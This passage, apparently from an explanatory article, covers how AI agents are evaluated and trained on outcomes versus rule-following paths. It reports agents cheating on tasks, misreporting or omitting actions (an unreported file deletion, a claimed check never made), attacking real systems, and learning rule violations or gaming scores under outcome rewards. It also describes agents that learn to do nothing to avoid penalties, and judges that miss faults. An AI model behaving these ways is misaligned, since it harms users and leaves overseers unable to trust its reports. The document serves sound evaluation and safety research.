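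- *Cost per unit of improvement.* Both learners gained 52 clean successes per block between the first block and the last. The fast learner paid 5.6 violations for each unit of that gain, and the careful learner 1.2.
- *Date of the last serious violation.* Suppose the fast learner last discussed an account without authentication in dispute 212, and the careful learner in dispute 388. On this measure the fast learner looks better.

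Over the whole run, the fast learner also won 279 clean refunds, compared with 242 for the other learner. Its 37 extra refunds came with 229 extra violations, or about six per extra refund. Whether the refunds justify the violations depends on what the violations were, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation with violations weighted by severity. These counts measure what theorists call strong violation, in which safe episodes don't cancel harmful ones as they can in weak violation.

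These measures can also mislead. Violations before competence can't be calculated for a learner that never reaches the threshold, and the cost per unit of improvement means little when the improvement is close to zero. A final stretch without serious violations may be due to chance. The careful learner had none in its last 112 disputes, but a fixed policy that commits one in 1% of disputes would match that about a third of the time.

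Most published evaluations of language-model agents, including all those described below, test models after training. Their results therefore cannot show how much harm a model would do while learning on live systems.

### Who decides that a step broke a rule

A program can check some rules without judgement, as Flynt's *GroundEval* does for agents that answer questions from company records. For each question, a "contract" lists where the agent must look, which records are off limits to the person it is answering for, and the date after which evidence does not count. The program compares the contract with the log of searches and fetched documents. For instance, an agent that says nobody wrote a report on an incident loses points if it never searched where such a report would be.

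Flynt tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions about a simulated company. In one case the model reported that a page did not exist, although it had never opened that page. Two other language models, which saw only the question and the reply, rated the response 0.9 and 0.85. *GroundEval* scored the answer 0 and the path 0.273, for a combined score of 0.191. The page did exist, so a simple comparison with the correct answer would also have caught the error, which makes this case weaker evidence for path scoring. The agent's conclusion was also wrong in Flynt's other two worked examples.

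Violation counts record breaches that an answer key cannot detect. On questions about what a particular employee could have known, the violation rate was 12.4%, which lowered the average combined score from 0.468 to 0.359. On one of these questions, the agent read transcripts that were closed to the employee's department and committed seven violations.

The same log always gets the same score, so if the contract hasn't changed, any change in the score must come from the agent. This makes the method useful for comparing versions of a model, but it can't correct a bad contract. The software drafts each contract from an agent's observed behavior, so a human reviewer has to notice when the draft lacks a check that the agent didn't need to make during the observation.

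Another way to avoid relying on judgement is to build detectable shortcuts into the tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for command-line and coding tasks, so a program can recognise when an agent takes a shortcut. An agent that finds a shortcut nobody planted could still escape detection.

Checking many rules requires interpreting language, and evaluators often use a language model, called a judge, to do this. Mohammadi tested how much such a judge can miss when it sees only the customer's request and the agent's reply. In the test, an agent at a simulated support desk must check that an order is eligible before refunding it. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program then made 300 faulty runs by introducing one fault into each. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged. For example, an agent that skips the eligibility check but refunds the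 right amount sends the customer the same message as one that follows the procedure.

The reply-only judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of these four types. It flagged the correct runs that the faulty ones came from just as often, because its input was identical for both. Its flag rate therefore depended on the kind of case and not on whether the fault was present. Mohammadi calls the difference between the two flag rates *paired discrimination*, and here it was zero.

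When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. With only 100 correct runs, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate still extends to 3.6%, which matters when faults are rare. If 5% of real runs were faulty, a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would mean that only about 55% of the judge's flags were correct, compared with 9% for the reply-only judge.

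The step-checking judge caught only 9 of 50 cases where an invented promise had been added to an otherwise correct reply. Eight of those nine involved the same sentence, an apology with a voucher. In another run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records, and the judge checked all six steps and passed the run. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it had 99% recall but could not tell good runs from bad ones.

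Both judges are small by current standards, so stronger models may well be better at spotting invented promises. But a stronger model that sees only the request and the reply can do no better on faults that leave the reply unchanged. Mohammadi's artificial faults were also easier to catch than natural ones. The step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 artificial cases in which the agent stopped too early, but only 6 of 13 when a real model ran the agent.

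Human checks on a judge tend to cover one kind of error better than the other. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm every successful case of cheating that its transcript-review tool reported, which removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cases. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested its automated monitor on examples of cheating that staff had found by hand, and treats its published rates as lower bounds. Kouremetis contrasts NIST's finding of cheating in 0.3% of logs on one cybersecurity benchmark with the newer audit's finding of cheating in 37.1% of passes. The gap does not measure how much the earlier review missed, because part of it must come from the different denominators (logs versus passes) and part may come from different models.

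### What current models do along the way

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests models at the point where a path could go wrong. The researchers took 157 recorded runs in which ordinary tool use had led to a risk, cut each one off at a risky moment and asked a model for its next thought and action. They then changed one feature at a time, such as how many people the action would affect or whether anyone could review it first. In one example, the user wants a computer shut down at midnight, and the altered version has the computer running an intensive-care monitor instead of a video editor. This produced 1,249 test items, which they gave to 20 models.

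Some items allow the agent to fulfil the request safely and others do not. The results differ sharply:

| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe route exists | Unsafe actions when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| General open-weight | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

The phone agent enters the second situation as soon as a representative refuses the refund. No permitted action will then get the money, so the agent ought to hand the case back. Most disputes may never reach a refusal, so an average over all of them could make the agent look much safer than it is after one.

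Removing human review had a particularly large effect. Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely on the original item, 45 became unsafe when nobody could check the action before it took effect. In one scenario, models that had held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company sent it once the user had authorised this in advance and become unavailable. Some people would count that authorisation as permission, so the label "unsafe" is debatable here.

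A panel of three language models assigned the labels by majority vote. To validate this approach, Shang and colleagues had three people label each of 84 actions as safe or unsafe. A larger panel of five models agreed with the human label on 78.6% of the actions, and on 97.4% of those where all five models agreed with each other. The sample deliberately included cases that split the panel, so accuracy on ordinary items may be higher. All of the 20 models tested had a higher unsafe rate when there was no safe route. Random labelling errors are unlikely to produce that pattern, but a judge biased towards "unsafe" on those items could exaggerate the gap. The test also stops after one decision, so it cannot show whether an agent would later notice its mistake or make it worse.

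In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers complete runs. The tracker's cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

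Faisal describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check on free disk space would have counted the run as a success.

The interval around Claude Opus 5.5's average runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models' averages mean little. An average of about 4% could come from an agent that cheats occasionally in every scenario or from one that cheats every time in one scenario out of 25. The second agent would be fairly easy to keep out of that scenario, provided someone knew which one it was.

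A full record sometimes lets an investigator test an explanation for a violation. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed several incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. To test whether the models attacked because they believed the instructions, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real and had Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to the exercise, hid nothing and in some cases tried to stop. A score for completing the exercise would show none of this.

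### The case for scoring only the outcome

Checking an outcome, such as a credit on an account, takes very little work. Checking the path takes more. Mohammadi's step-checking judge needed about ten seconds of computing per run, for conversations of around six steps, and a path contract also needs a human reviewer. People also disagree less about outcomes than about actions. The people who labelled actions for Shang and colleagues agreed with each other about what was safe only 88.9% of the time.

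Path scoring can also penalise an agent for taking a valid but unexpected path. In *DynSTEER*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise evaluators that compare every run with a single reference path, since many tasks have several good solutions. Mohammadi encountered this problem with a rule that required tools to be used in a fixed order. On scripted runs, the rule caught every case of one fault that the main checker had missed, with no false alarms. On runs by a real model, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the main checker had passed. Some of those 27 may have contained real faults, but a rule that rejects more than half of apparently acceptable runs is not very useful as an alarm.

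Shi and colleagues propose a looser standard. A language model drafts several plans for a task, and the evaluator keeps only the steps and ordering requirements that most of the plans share. An agent can then take any route that includes those steps in the required order. On a set of software tasks, scoring runs this way spread the models' scores further apart than judging each run as a whole, raising the measure of separation from 0.032 to 0.086. Wider separation helps only if the models are ranked correctly, and this measure alone can't show whether they are.

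The phone agent's rules mostly avoid the problem because they limit what the agent may do without prescribing a route. An agent that gets the refund by asking for a supervisor, or by quoting an obscure clause in the contract, breaks none of them. Chen and colleagues' efficiency score would be more likely to undervalue an unusual route, because it credits a step for bringing the agent's findings closer in meaning to the correct answer. A search that helps by ruling out a wrong answer may therefore get no credit.

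An evaluator on a small budget could check every outcome but audit the paths of only a random sample of successes. Ten audits of agent A's successes would almost certainly find a violation, since it broke a rule in 60 of its 90 successes. About 65% of the time, ten audits of agent B's successes would miss all three in which it broke a rule.

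## Why training on outcomes alone misses the path

Agent A broke a rule in 60 of its 90 successes, which an auditor can see in its logs, but an outcome reward gives all 90 the same score. That reward gives an agent no incentive to keep a rule that doesn't affect success, and an incentive to break any rule that makes success less likely. GRPO's dead updates are a separate problem. When all the attempts in a group fail or all succeed, the group uses live calls but produces no training signal.

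### When breaking a rule pays

Suppose that at some point in a dispute the phone agent breaks a rule with probability $q$ and keeps it otherwise. Let $s_b$ be its chance of a refund after breaking the rule and $s_k$ its chance after keeping it. The expected outcome reward is

$$J = q\,s_b + (1-q)\,s_k$$

A model typically sets such a probability through an adjustable score $x$, with $q = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and training moves $x$ in whichever direction raises $J$. The slope is

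$$\frac{dJ}{dx} = q(1-q)(s_b - s_k)$$

If the rule has no effect on the refund, the slope is zero. An agent that starts out breaking the rule in half its disputes will keep doing so, apart from random drift. If breaking the rule helps even slightly, the slope is positive for every $q$ between 0 and 1, so training keeps pushing $q$ up. Nothing in the outcome reward reverses this rise, though GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model may stop it before $q$ reaches 1.

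Li and Shi's agents trained on outcomes alone learned to solve system-administration and customer-service tasks, but they broke rules in nearly every episode. One of these rules was not to repeat a request straight after a refusal. The share of episodes with broken rules doesn't separate habits the model already had from habits it picked up in training. Li and Shi call their rules "outcome-neutral", which suggests that breaking them doesn't affect the success rate, but they also write that breaking such rules often raises it.

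*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO training on tasks whose instructions stated the rules. In one task, the agent completes jobs using its own computer and an outside service, with a cap on its requests to the service. It can always finish without breaking the rules, but exceeding the cap gets more work done and earns more reward than any strategy that follows them. Training raised the share of runs with a violation from 27.1% to 75.0%. It also made the model better at the job, raising its score for verified work from 0.834 to 0.999 when it had permission to make more requests. A test of ability alone would therefore have shown only improvement.

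In another of Shen's tasks, the agent had to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked. Training brought the reported score close to its maximum while the agent did less actual repair.

Shen designed these tasks to reward violations, so the results can't show how often ordinary training data rewards them. But violations don't have to be rewarded often for a model to learn to commit them. Even when only about a quarter of the training tasks rewarded a violation, the model committed violations that increased its reward in 97.9% of test runs on the capped-requests task after 128 updates.

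### When a whole group fails or succeeds

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, then $G$ independent rollouts all get the same result with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out. Dividing $G$ by the probability of a mixed result gives the average number of rollouts needed for one informative group:

| Success rate | Groups of 4 with one result | Groups of 8 with one result | Rollouts per informative group (4 / 8) |
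|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 102 / 104 |
| 8% | 72% | 51% | 14 / 16 |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | 4.6 / 8.1 |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 22 / 24 |

Larger groups don't help much at a success rate of 1%, because it takes about 100 rollouts to see one success regardless of group size.

The success rate falls quickly as tasks get longer. An agent that must pass ten stages, each with a 50% chance, succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a simulated task that needed over 12 million samples for a single success. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training language models, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 training steps because the task was too hard for the model. The model can't get out of this situation by itself, because it can't succeed until it learns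 more and has no successes to learn from.

Uninformative rollouts can also shrink the update from informative ones. Many implementations average the update over the whole batch, so rollouts with zero advantage add nothing to the sum but still count in the denominator. *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that with groups of eight rollouts on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, about 40% of the batch had zero advantage. Updates were therefore about 60% as large as they would have been if the average had excluded those rollouts.

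*DAPO* (2025) introduced a popular remedy, which is to keep drawing new groups until the batch contains only mixed ones. This removes the dilution, but the hardest tasks are most likely to drop out. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the method for this and gives harder tasks more rollouts instead. That makes a rare success more likely to turn up, but it can't help where the success rate is zero.

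### What a second score can add

A designer could instead give each rollout a second score Φ, for how the agent acted, and train on $R = O + \beta\Phi$, where $O$ is the outcome reward and β is a weight. Averages add, so each rollout's deviation from the group mean splits into two parts:

$$R_i - \bar R = (O_i - \bar O) + \beta(\Phi_i - \bar\Phi)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the group gives the identity that Li and Shi build their argument on:

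$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \operatorname{Var}(O) + \beta^2\operatorname{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\operatorname{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

If every rollout fails, $O_i - \bar O$ is zero throughout. Both the variance of $O$ and the covariance vanish, which leaves $\beta^2\operatorname{Var}(\Phi)$. Suppose that four phone disputes all end without a refund, and take β = 1:

| Rollout | Outcome | Path score | Advantage |
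|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticates and gets the dispute registered | 0 | +1 | +1.41 |
| Stays on hold until closing time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls again after a refusal | 0 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Stays on hold until closing time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The path scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5, so their standard deviation is about 0.71. Dividing the scores by this gives the advantages in the last column.

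Li and Shi describe the advantage as the within-group variance, which is imprecise. An advantage measures how far one rollout's score is from the group mean, whereas the variance describes the spread of the whole group. If the variance is zero, every advantage in the group is zero. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of a nonzero variance doesn't matter. In the table, β = 0.01 would give the same advantages as β = 1, apart from the effect of any small constant in the denominator. When every rollout in a group fails, the path score supplies the entire update, so a designer can't limit its influence just by giving it a small weight.

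Variance in Φ also does not guarantee a useful update. Suppose two rollouts win refunds but break a rule, for a path score of −1 each, and two others fail without breaking any rules. With β = 1, all four totals are 0 and the update is zero, because the negative covariance between outcome and path score cancels both variances. A score drawn at random would have plenty of variance, but the agent would learn nothing useful from it. Li and Shi write that a signal helps exactly when it supplies variance the outcome lacks, but when the outcome has no variance, this condition is necessary but not sufficient.

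Their own training also differs from the formula, because they normalise the outcome and path scores separately and assign each path score to the action that produced it. When they combined all the scores into one number per rollout, the agent needed twice as many episodes to reach the same success rate.

### Experiments with progress signals

A *progress signal* is a positive reward for a verified intermediate step towards success. Li and Shi tested one on chains of file operations, with a 4-billion-parameter model that completed all four stages about 8% of the time before training. The agent earned credit for meeting an outstanding obligation and lost points for breaking a rule, for instance by overwriting a file it had not read. The test therefore covers progress credit and penalties together. They counted an update as dead when every rollout failed and the rewards showed no spread:

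| Training | Dead updates | Rollouts generated per rollout used | Batches generated per live update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 65% | 1 | 2.9 |
| DAPO | 54% | 5.6 | 12.2 |
| Outcome plus signal | 8% | 1 | 1.1 |

The last column follows from the other two. It is a little unfair to DAPO because DAPO's live updates should contain more informative groups, but the extra sampling clearly produced few additional updates.

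Li and Shi then moved to theorem proving, using algebra problems from miniF2F, a set of competition-style mathematics problems in a form that a program can check. The agent earned credit each time the proof checker confirmed that fewer goals remained to be proved, so a failed attempt with one goal left could outscore one with three left. About 16 of 40 updates were dead in outcome-only training, and none were in training with this credit.

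The next table shows how many iterations each version needed to reach a 90% success rate. Muon and AdamW are optimisers, the procedures that turn each batch's results into changes to the model's weights. A run diverges when training breaks down and does not recover.

| Model | Training | Optimiser | Iterations to 90% | Final success | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | With signal | Muon | 4.4 ± 0.5 | 100% | 0 of 5 |
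| 4B | With signal, later faded out | Muon | 5.3 ± 0.5 | 99% | 0 of 3 |
| 4B | Outcome only | Muon | 7.0 ± 0.7 | 100% | 1 of 5 |
| 30B | With signal | Muon | 5.4 ± 1.0 | 100% | 0 of 5 |
| 30B | Outcome only | Muon | 8.5 ± 0.5 | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| 30B | Outcome only | AdamW | 19.2 ± 1.9 | 97% | 0 of 5 |

With the same optimiser, the signal made training about 1.6 times faster at both sizes. It did not raise final success, since nearly every run that didn't diverge ended at or near 100%. The averages leave out diverged runs, so the 8.5 is an average of two runs.

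Li and Shi recommend Muon as a stable optimiser, but outcome-only training diverged under it in four of ten runs. Elsewhere, they treat Muon as the fast, risky choice and AdamW as the safe one. They also report that, at the larger size, training with the signal was about 3.6 times faster than outcome-only training with AdamW. That comparison changes both the optimiser and the reward, and they did not run the signal with AdamW, so how much of the speedup comes from the signal is unknown.

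An early single run showed a 2.4-fold speed-up, but when Li and Shi repeated the same configuration, training was slower with the signal. They attribute this to uncontrolled randomness in how the system generates rollouts, and they report only the repeated runs. Five runs per configuration is not many, but the speed-up at the smaller size appeared in every matched pair.

### Progress the agent never makes

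In software repair, a natural progress signal is the share of hidden tests that the agent's changes cause to pass. Li and Shi found that two thirds of 48 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, had only one failing test. For those tasks, the share of tests passed is the same as the outcome. On the rest, they ran 156 rollouts with a 30-billion-parameter model, and none passed a hidden test. If the rollouts were independent, the true rate of partial progress could still be as high as about 2%, but a group of eight rollouts would rarely contain any.

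Rewarding easier steps changed what the agent did but did not make it succeed. On similar bugs, Li and Shi rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for running tests and making edits, and penalised habits such as editing without testing. Productive actions per episode rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, but stayed at about 1.5 under the outcome reward. Part of the rise is automatic because those actions were rewarded directly. The penalised habits also declined, but the success rate stayed at zero throughout.

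The clearest failure Li and Shi report involved a hidden precondition. To change a protected file, the agent first had to read an access-control file and request permission. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its prompt. Under outcome-only training and DAPO, every update was dead. The progress signal reduced the share of dead updates to 76%, but success remained at zero because the live updates couldn't reinforce a step that no rollout contained. After Li and Shi added one scripted demonstration, the agent succeeded on every held-out test. They compare the task to a bank's authentication step. Many preconditions should be easier to discover on the telephone, because a human representative who wants a date of birth will usually ask for it.

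*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reached a similar conclusion on a graph-search task. Several methods, including denser rewards and incentives for variety, all failed when the starting model never found a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training set worked, without changing the learning algorithm or demonstrating the hard task.

Papers disagree about how often progress signals are available. Li and Shi argue that in real environments bad moves are easy to detect but progress can't be certified. *ProCredit* (2026) argues that progress can be measured on tasks with several acceptance checks, because a program can rerun the checks after every turn and reward any increase in the share passed. In its example, two attempts to change a set of alarms both fail, but one correctly changes a time and disables an alarm along the way. *T1*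 (2026) similarly rewards command-line agents for each check they pass, because complete successes were too rare to learn from, but it notes that another dataset had too few checks for this to work. The disagreement seems to come mostly from differences between tasks. A phone company's billing system offers one obvious check, the 40-dollar credit, and a designer would have to add others, such as whether the company has opened a case.

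Some methods use a second score only when outcomes don't distinguish between the rollouts in a group. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) rewards coverage only in groups where every rollout fails, and *VeriGate* (2026) does the same with learned step scores. This keeps a flawed progress signal from overriding real successes. But it would be a poor way to enforce rules, because it would not penalise a rollout that got a refund through a forbidden call if another rollout in the group had failed.

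### When outcome feedback is enough

These results concern GRPO, and other algorithms can get more out of a failure. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that explores for itself and sees one number at the end of each episode, equal on average to the sum of hidden per-step rewards. They prove that it can find a policy within ε of the best in roughly

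$$\frac{C\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps and $d$ measures how complicated the possible reward and value functions are. $C$ is the *coverability*, which is small when a single spread of situations and actions represents reasonably well what every policy would encounter. The learner also needs a set of candidate functions rich enough to include good approximations of the true ones. Under these conditions, the guarantee is only about a factor of $H$ worse than for a comparable algorithm that sees every step's reward.

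Chen and colleagues' general algorithm keeps all past episodes and looks for the most optimistic explanation that still fits them. A failed episode can rule out an explanation, so it counts as evidence even when every other episode failed. GRPO discards this information because it compares only the rollouts in the current group. But the algorithm must solve an optimisation problem, which they describe as computationally inefficient, so it is not a practical replacement for GRPO in training a language model.

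They also construct a two-step task in which outcome feedback is exponentially worse. The agent must find a hidden direction $v$ in $d$-dimensional space by choosing from a list of directions whose length grows exponentially with $d$. If its choice has alignment $z$ with $v$, where 1 is a perfect match, the average rewards are

$$r_1 = \tfrac13\left[\max(z-b,\,0) + z + 1\right], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13(1-z)$$

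With $b = 2/3$, every wrong choice on the list has an alignment of at most 2/3:

| Alignment | Step 1 reward | Step 2 reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

A learner that sees both rewards can tell when its guesses are getting closer to the right answer, and it needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. A learner that sees only the total gets the same average for every wrong answer, because $z$ cancels in the sum, so it has to try the directions more or less one by one. This is consistent with the positive result because each choice leads to a different state, which makes the coverability exponential in $d$ as well. In real tasks, the useful information seldom cancels so exactly, so the construction shows what can happen but gives little evidence about what usually happens.

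*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that outcome labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, $H$, if the learner uses recorded data that covers the relevant behaviour. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) narrow the gap to one extra factor of $H$ when the objective is a sum over steps. When an episode succeeds only if every step does, they show that a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ recordings, or about a million for 20 steps. A billing dispute is closer to this case than to a sum, though a pretrained model has already learned a good deal about telephone calls and doesn't start from the worst case.

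All of these guarantees assume that the outcome reflects everything the designer cares about. If a rule has no effect on the outcome, an agent trained only on outcomes can't learn it, no matter how many episodes it completes.

### The cost in live calls

Suppose the phone agent wins 8% of its disputes and trains on groups of four similar ones. It needs about 14 disputes for each informative group, so 100 such groups take about 1,400 disputes, and it learns nothing from around 1,000 of them. At the two violations per dispute assumed earlier, it commits about 2,800 violations. At a success rate of 1%, the same 100 groups take about 10,000 disputes. *DAPO* suggests that resampling need not slow training much, because the longest rollouts usually determine how long generation takes. That may be true on a cluster of processors, but on live lines people still have to answer the calls that training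 discards.

Checking for variation before any live training therefore makes sense. Li and Shi suggest measuring the variance of the progress score on a small number of rollouts by the untrained policy, and *What Broke & Why* recommends a similar check of group diversity. For the phone agent, these rollouts could take place in a simulated call centre. Sixty independent rollouts have about a 95% chance of including at least one example of something that happens in 5% of rollouts. If neither the outcome nor the progress score varies, the designer should look for demonstrations or easier disputes before letting the agent make real calls.

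The number of disputes needed for an informative group rises again once the agent is good at winning. At a success rate of 95%, it is about 22, because 81% of groups of four contain only refunds. Even if three of the four refunds in such a group came from forbidden calls, all four rollouts would get an advantage of zero.

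## Designing penalties for forbidden actions

A penalty for each forbidden call would fix the problem with that group, because the one clean refund would score higher than the other three. But an agent can avoid every penalty by never making a call. Li and Shi call this failure the *inaction trap* and blame it on badly designed penalties, not on penalties in general. Their method, RLVP, keeps the outcome reward and adds a second set of signals for individual actions.

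### Attaching the penalty to the action

RLVP works as follows:

1. A program checks each action against the rules, using only the action and the state just before it.
2. If the action breaks a rule, its tokens get a penalty of −λ. If it meets an outstanding obligation, such as authenticating, they get a credit of +β.
3. Every token also gets the usual advantage for the outcome. Training normalises the two kinds of signal separately before combining them, so that the outcome does not drown out the much rarer path signals.
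4. A few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour go into the training data at the start.
5. Once violations have almost disappeared, training gradually fades out the penalties and credits.

If each violation costs λ, the unlawful path from the opening example produces these signals:

| Call | Violations | Obligation met | Path signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dials outside business hours | Authenticates | β − λ |
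| 2 | Dials after a refusal | Authenticates | β − λ |
| 3 | Dials after a refusal | Authenticates | β − λ |
| 4 | Dials after a refusal, exceeds three calls, discusses the account without authenticating | None | −3λ |

If the credit β for authenticating were larger than the penalty λ for a forbidden call, the agent would gain net reward from every forbidden call in which it authenticated. The designer can prevent this by keeping β below λ or by giving the credit only once per dispute.

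Attaching signals to actions also helps when the reward for a refund and the penalty for a broken rule cancel out, as described earlier. RLVP would penalize only the forbidden action and still reinforce the rest of a winning call. The forbidden action also gets some of the credit for the refund, so the penalty has to outweigh whatever the action adds to the chance of winning.

### How large the penalty should be

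Li and Shi give no numerical values for λ and β. The estimate that follows is not theirs, and it assumes that the agent maximises plain expected return, with no normalisation. Let a refund be worth 1, and suppose that an agent that tries to follow the rules wins with probability $p$. Breaking a rule on purpose raises this probability by Δ. The agent also commits $q$ accidental violations per dispute on average, for instance by dialling at 17:01. With $p = 0.6$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $q = 0.5$, the expected returns are:

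| Strategy | Expected return | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rule on purpose | $p + \Delta - \lambda(q+1)$ | 0.625 | −0.05 | −1.55 |
| Try to keep the rule | $p - \lambda q$ | 0.575 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the rule beats breaking it when λ is above Δ, and it beats doing nothing when λ is below $p/q$. The useful range is therefore

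$$\Delta < \lambda < \frac{p}{q}$$

which here runs from 0.1 to 1.2.

An agent at the start of training might win only 2% of its disputes. Then $p/q$ is 0.04, which is below Δ, so no penalty makes keeping the rule the best choice. With λ = 0.5, trying to keep the rule returns −0.23 on average and doing nothing returns 0. A beginner therefore learns not to make calls under the same penalty that works well for a competent agent.

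The range exists only when $p$ is greater than $q\Delta$, which is 5% in this example. A penalty of 0.5 is safe only once the agent wins more than 25% of its disputes. A designer can raise $p$ with demonstrations or easier disputes, lower $q$ by having the agent practise the rules in a simulator, or increase the penalty as the agent improves, which some constrained methods do automatically.

A penalty λ based on the average Δ can be too small. Suppose breaking the rule helps very little in most disputes, but breaking it by calling again after a refusal wins 30% of the time. Following the rule at that point wins nothing, so λ has to exceed 0.3 there, whatever the average is.

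The lower limit also raises a doubt about fading out the penalty. When λ falls to zero, a deliberate violation gains the agent Δ again. This is harmless if breaking the rule has no effect on success. But if breaking it helps at all, an agent that keeps learning from live calls after the penalty is gone would have an incentive to relearn the violation.

Normalisation makes the right penalty size harder to calculate. If training divides the path signals by their own standard deviation, doubling both λ and β has no effect. In that case, only the ratio of λ to β and the overall weight on the path signals matter.

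### What keeps an agent out of the inaction trap

Li and Shi recommend four design rules:

- Penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress.
- Keep the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.
- Make sure that the agent performs the compliant action at least sometimes early in training, and that it has no cheaper way to earn the credit.

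Li and Shi support their claims with ablations, which remove one component to see what difference it makes. The clearest ablation concerns the outcome reward. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems with five different signals, three times each. When the only signal was a penalty for every failed proof step, success fell to about zero in all three runs, presumably because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. The model kept working in every run with the three signals that had no penalty. When Li and Shi combined the penalty with a credit for progress, two runs collapsed and the third reached 100% success.

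So a credit does not reliably make up for a badly chosen penalty. This penalty was badly chosen because failed steps are a normal part of finding a proof. Similarly, penalizing the phone agent for every refusal it receives would teach it to avoid difficult disputes.

On the system-administration and customer-service tasks, penalties without credits and demonstrations did not reliably produce an agent that succeeded without violations. Removing the credits made learning slower and less stable. On the chains of file operations, leaving the signals at full strength instead of fading them made the agent drift towards long episodes padded with needless compliance.

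A harder test used τ-bench, a benchmark of airline customer service. Under general rules, such as confirming before making a risky tool call, a 4-billion-parameter model stopped acting within a few iterations, because it could avoid violations by not making the calls. This did not happen with rules from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, when training phased them out early.

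Even so, none of the rules beat outcome-only training on average. Over 20 iterations, the training reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome alone, and from 0.10 to 0.35 with rules such as a ban on changing basic-economy reservations. Li and Shi say in their summary of the main experiments that penalties did not reduce task success, but on this benchmark they apparently did. Their explanation is that the main difficulty is working out which permitted change the customer wants, and a list of forbidden actions does not help with that.

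An agent will learn to avoid penalties by doing nothing only if doing nothing is not itself penalised. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the household tasks of ALFWorld, with a penalty for every step whose observation repeated an earlier one. This is close to penalising a lack of progress, yet the agent did not stop acting. Every impossible action in ALFWorld produces the message "Nothing happens", which counts as a repeat from its second appearance in an episode, so idling was about the most heavily penalised thing the agent could do.

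Their training figures show that around the 25th training step, the agent succeeded in 11.4% of episodes and repeated about 30 observations in each, which puts the limit on the penalty, $p/q$, at about 0.004. The actual penalty was 0.025, over six times that limit. Training still worked because the limit assumes that an agent can escape the penalty by doing nothing, and this agent could not.

The size of the penalty still mattered. Dupty and colleagues tried three sizes, each a fraction of the reward for success. The last column, which follows from the 50-step limit on episodes, gives the most that repeats could cost in one episode:

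| Penalty per repeat | Result | Largest total penalty per episode, in successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | Training became unstable | About 5 |
| 1/40 | Clear improvement | About 1.25 |
| 1/100 | Same as the baseline | About 0.5 |

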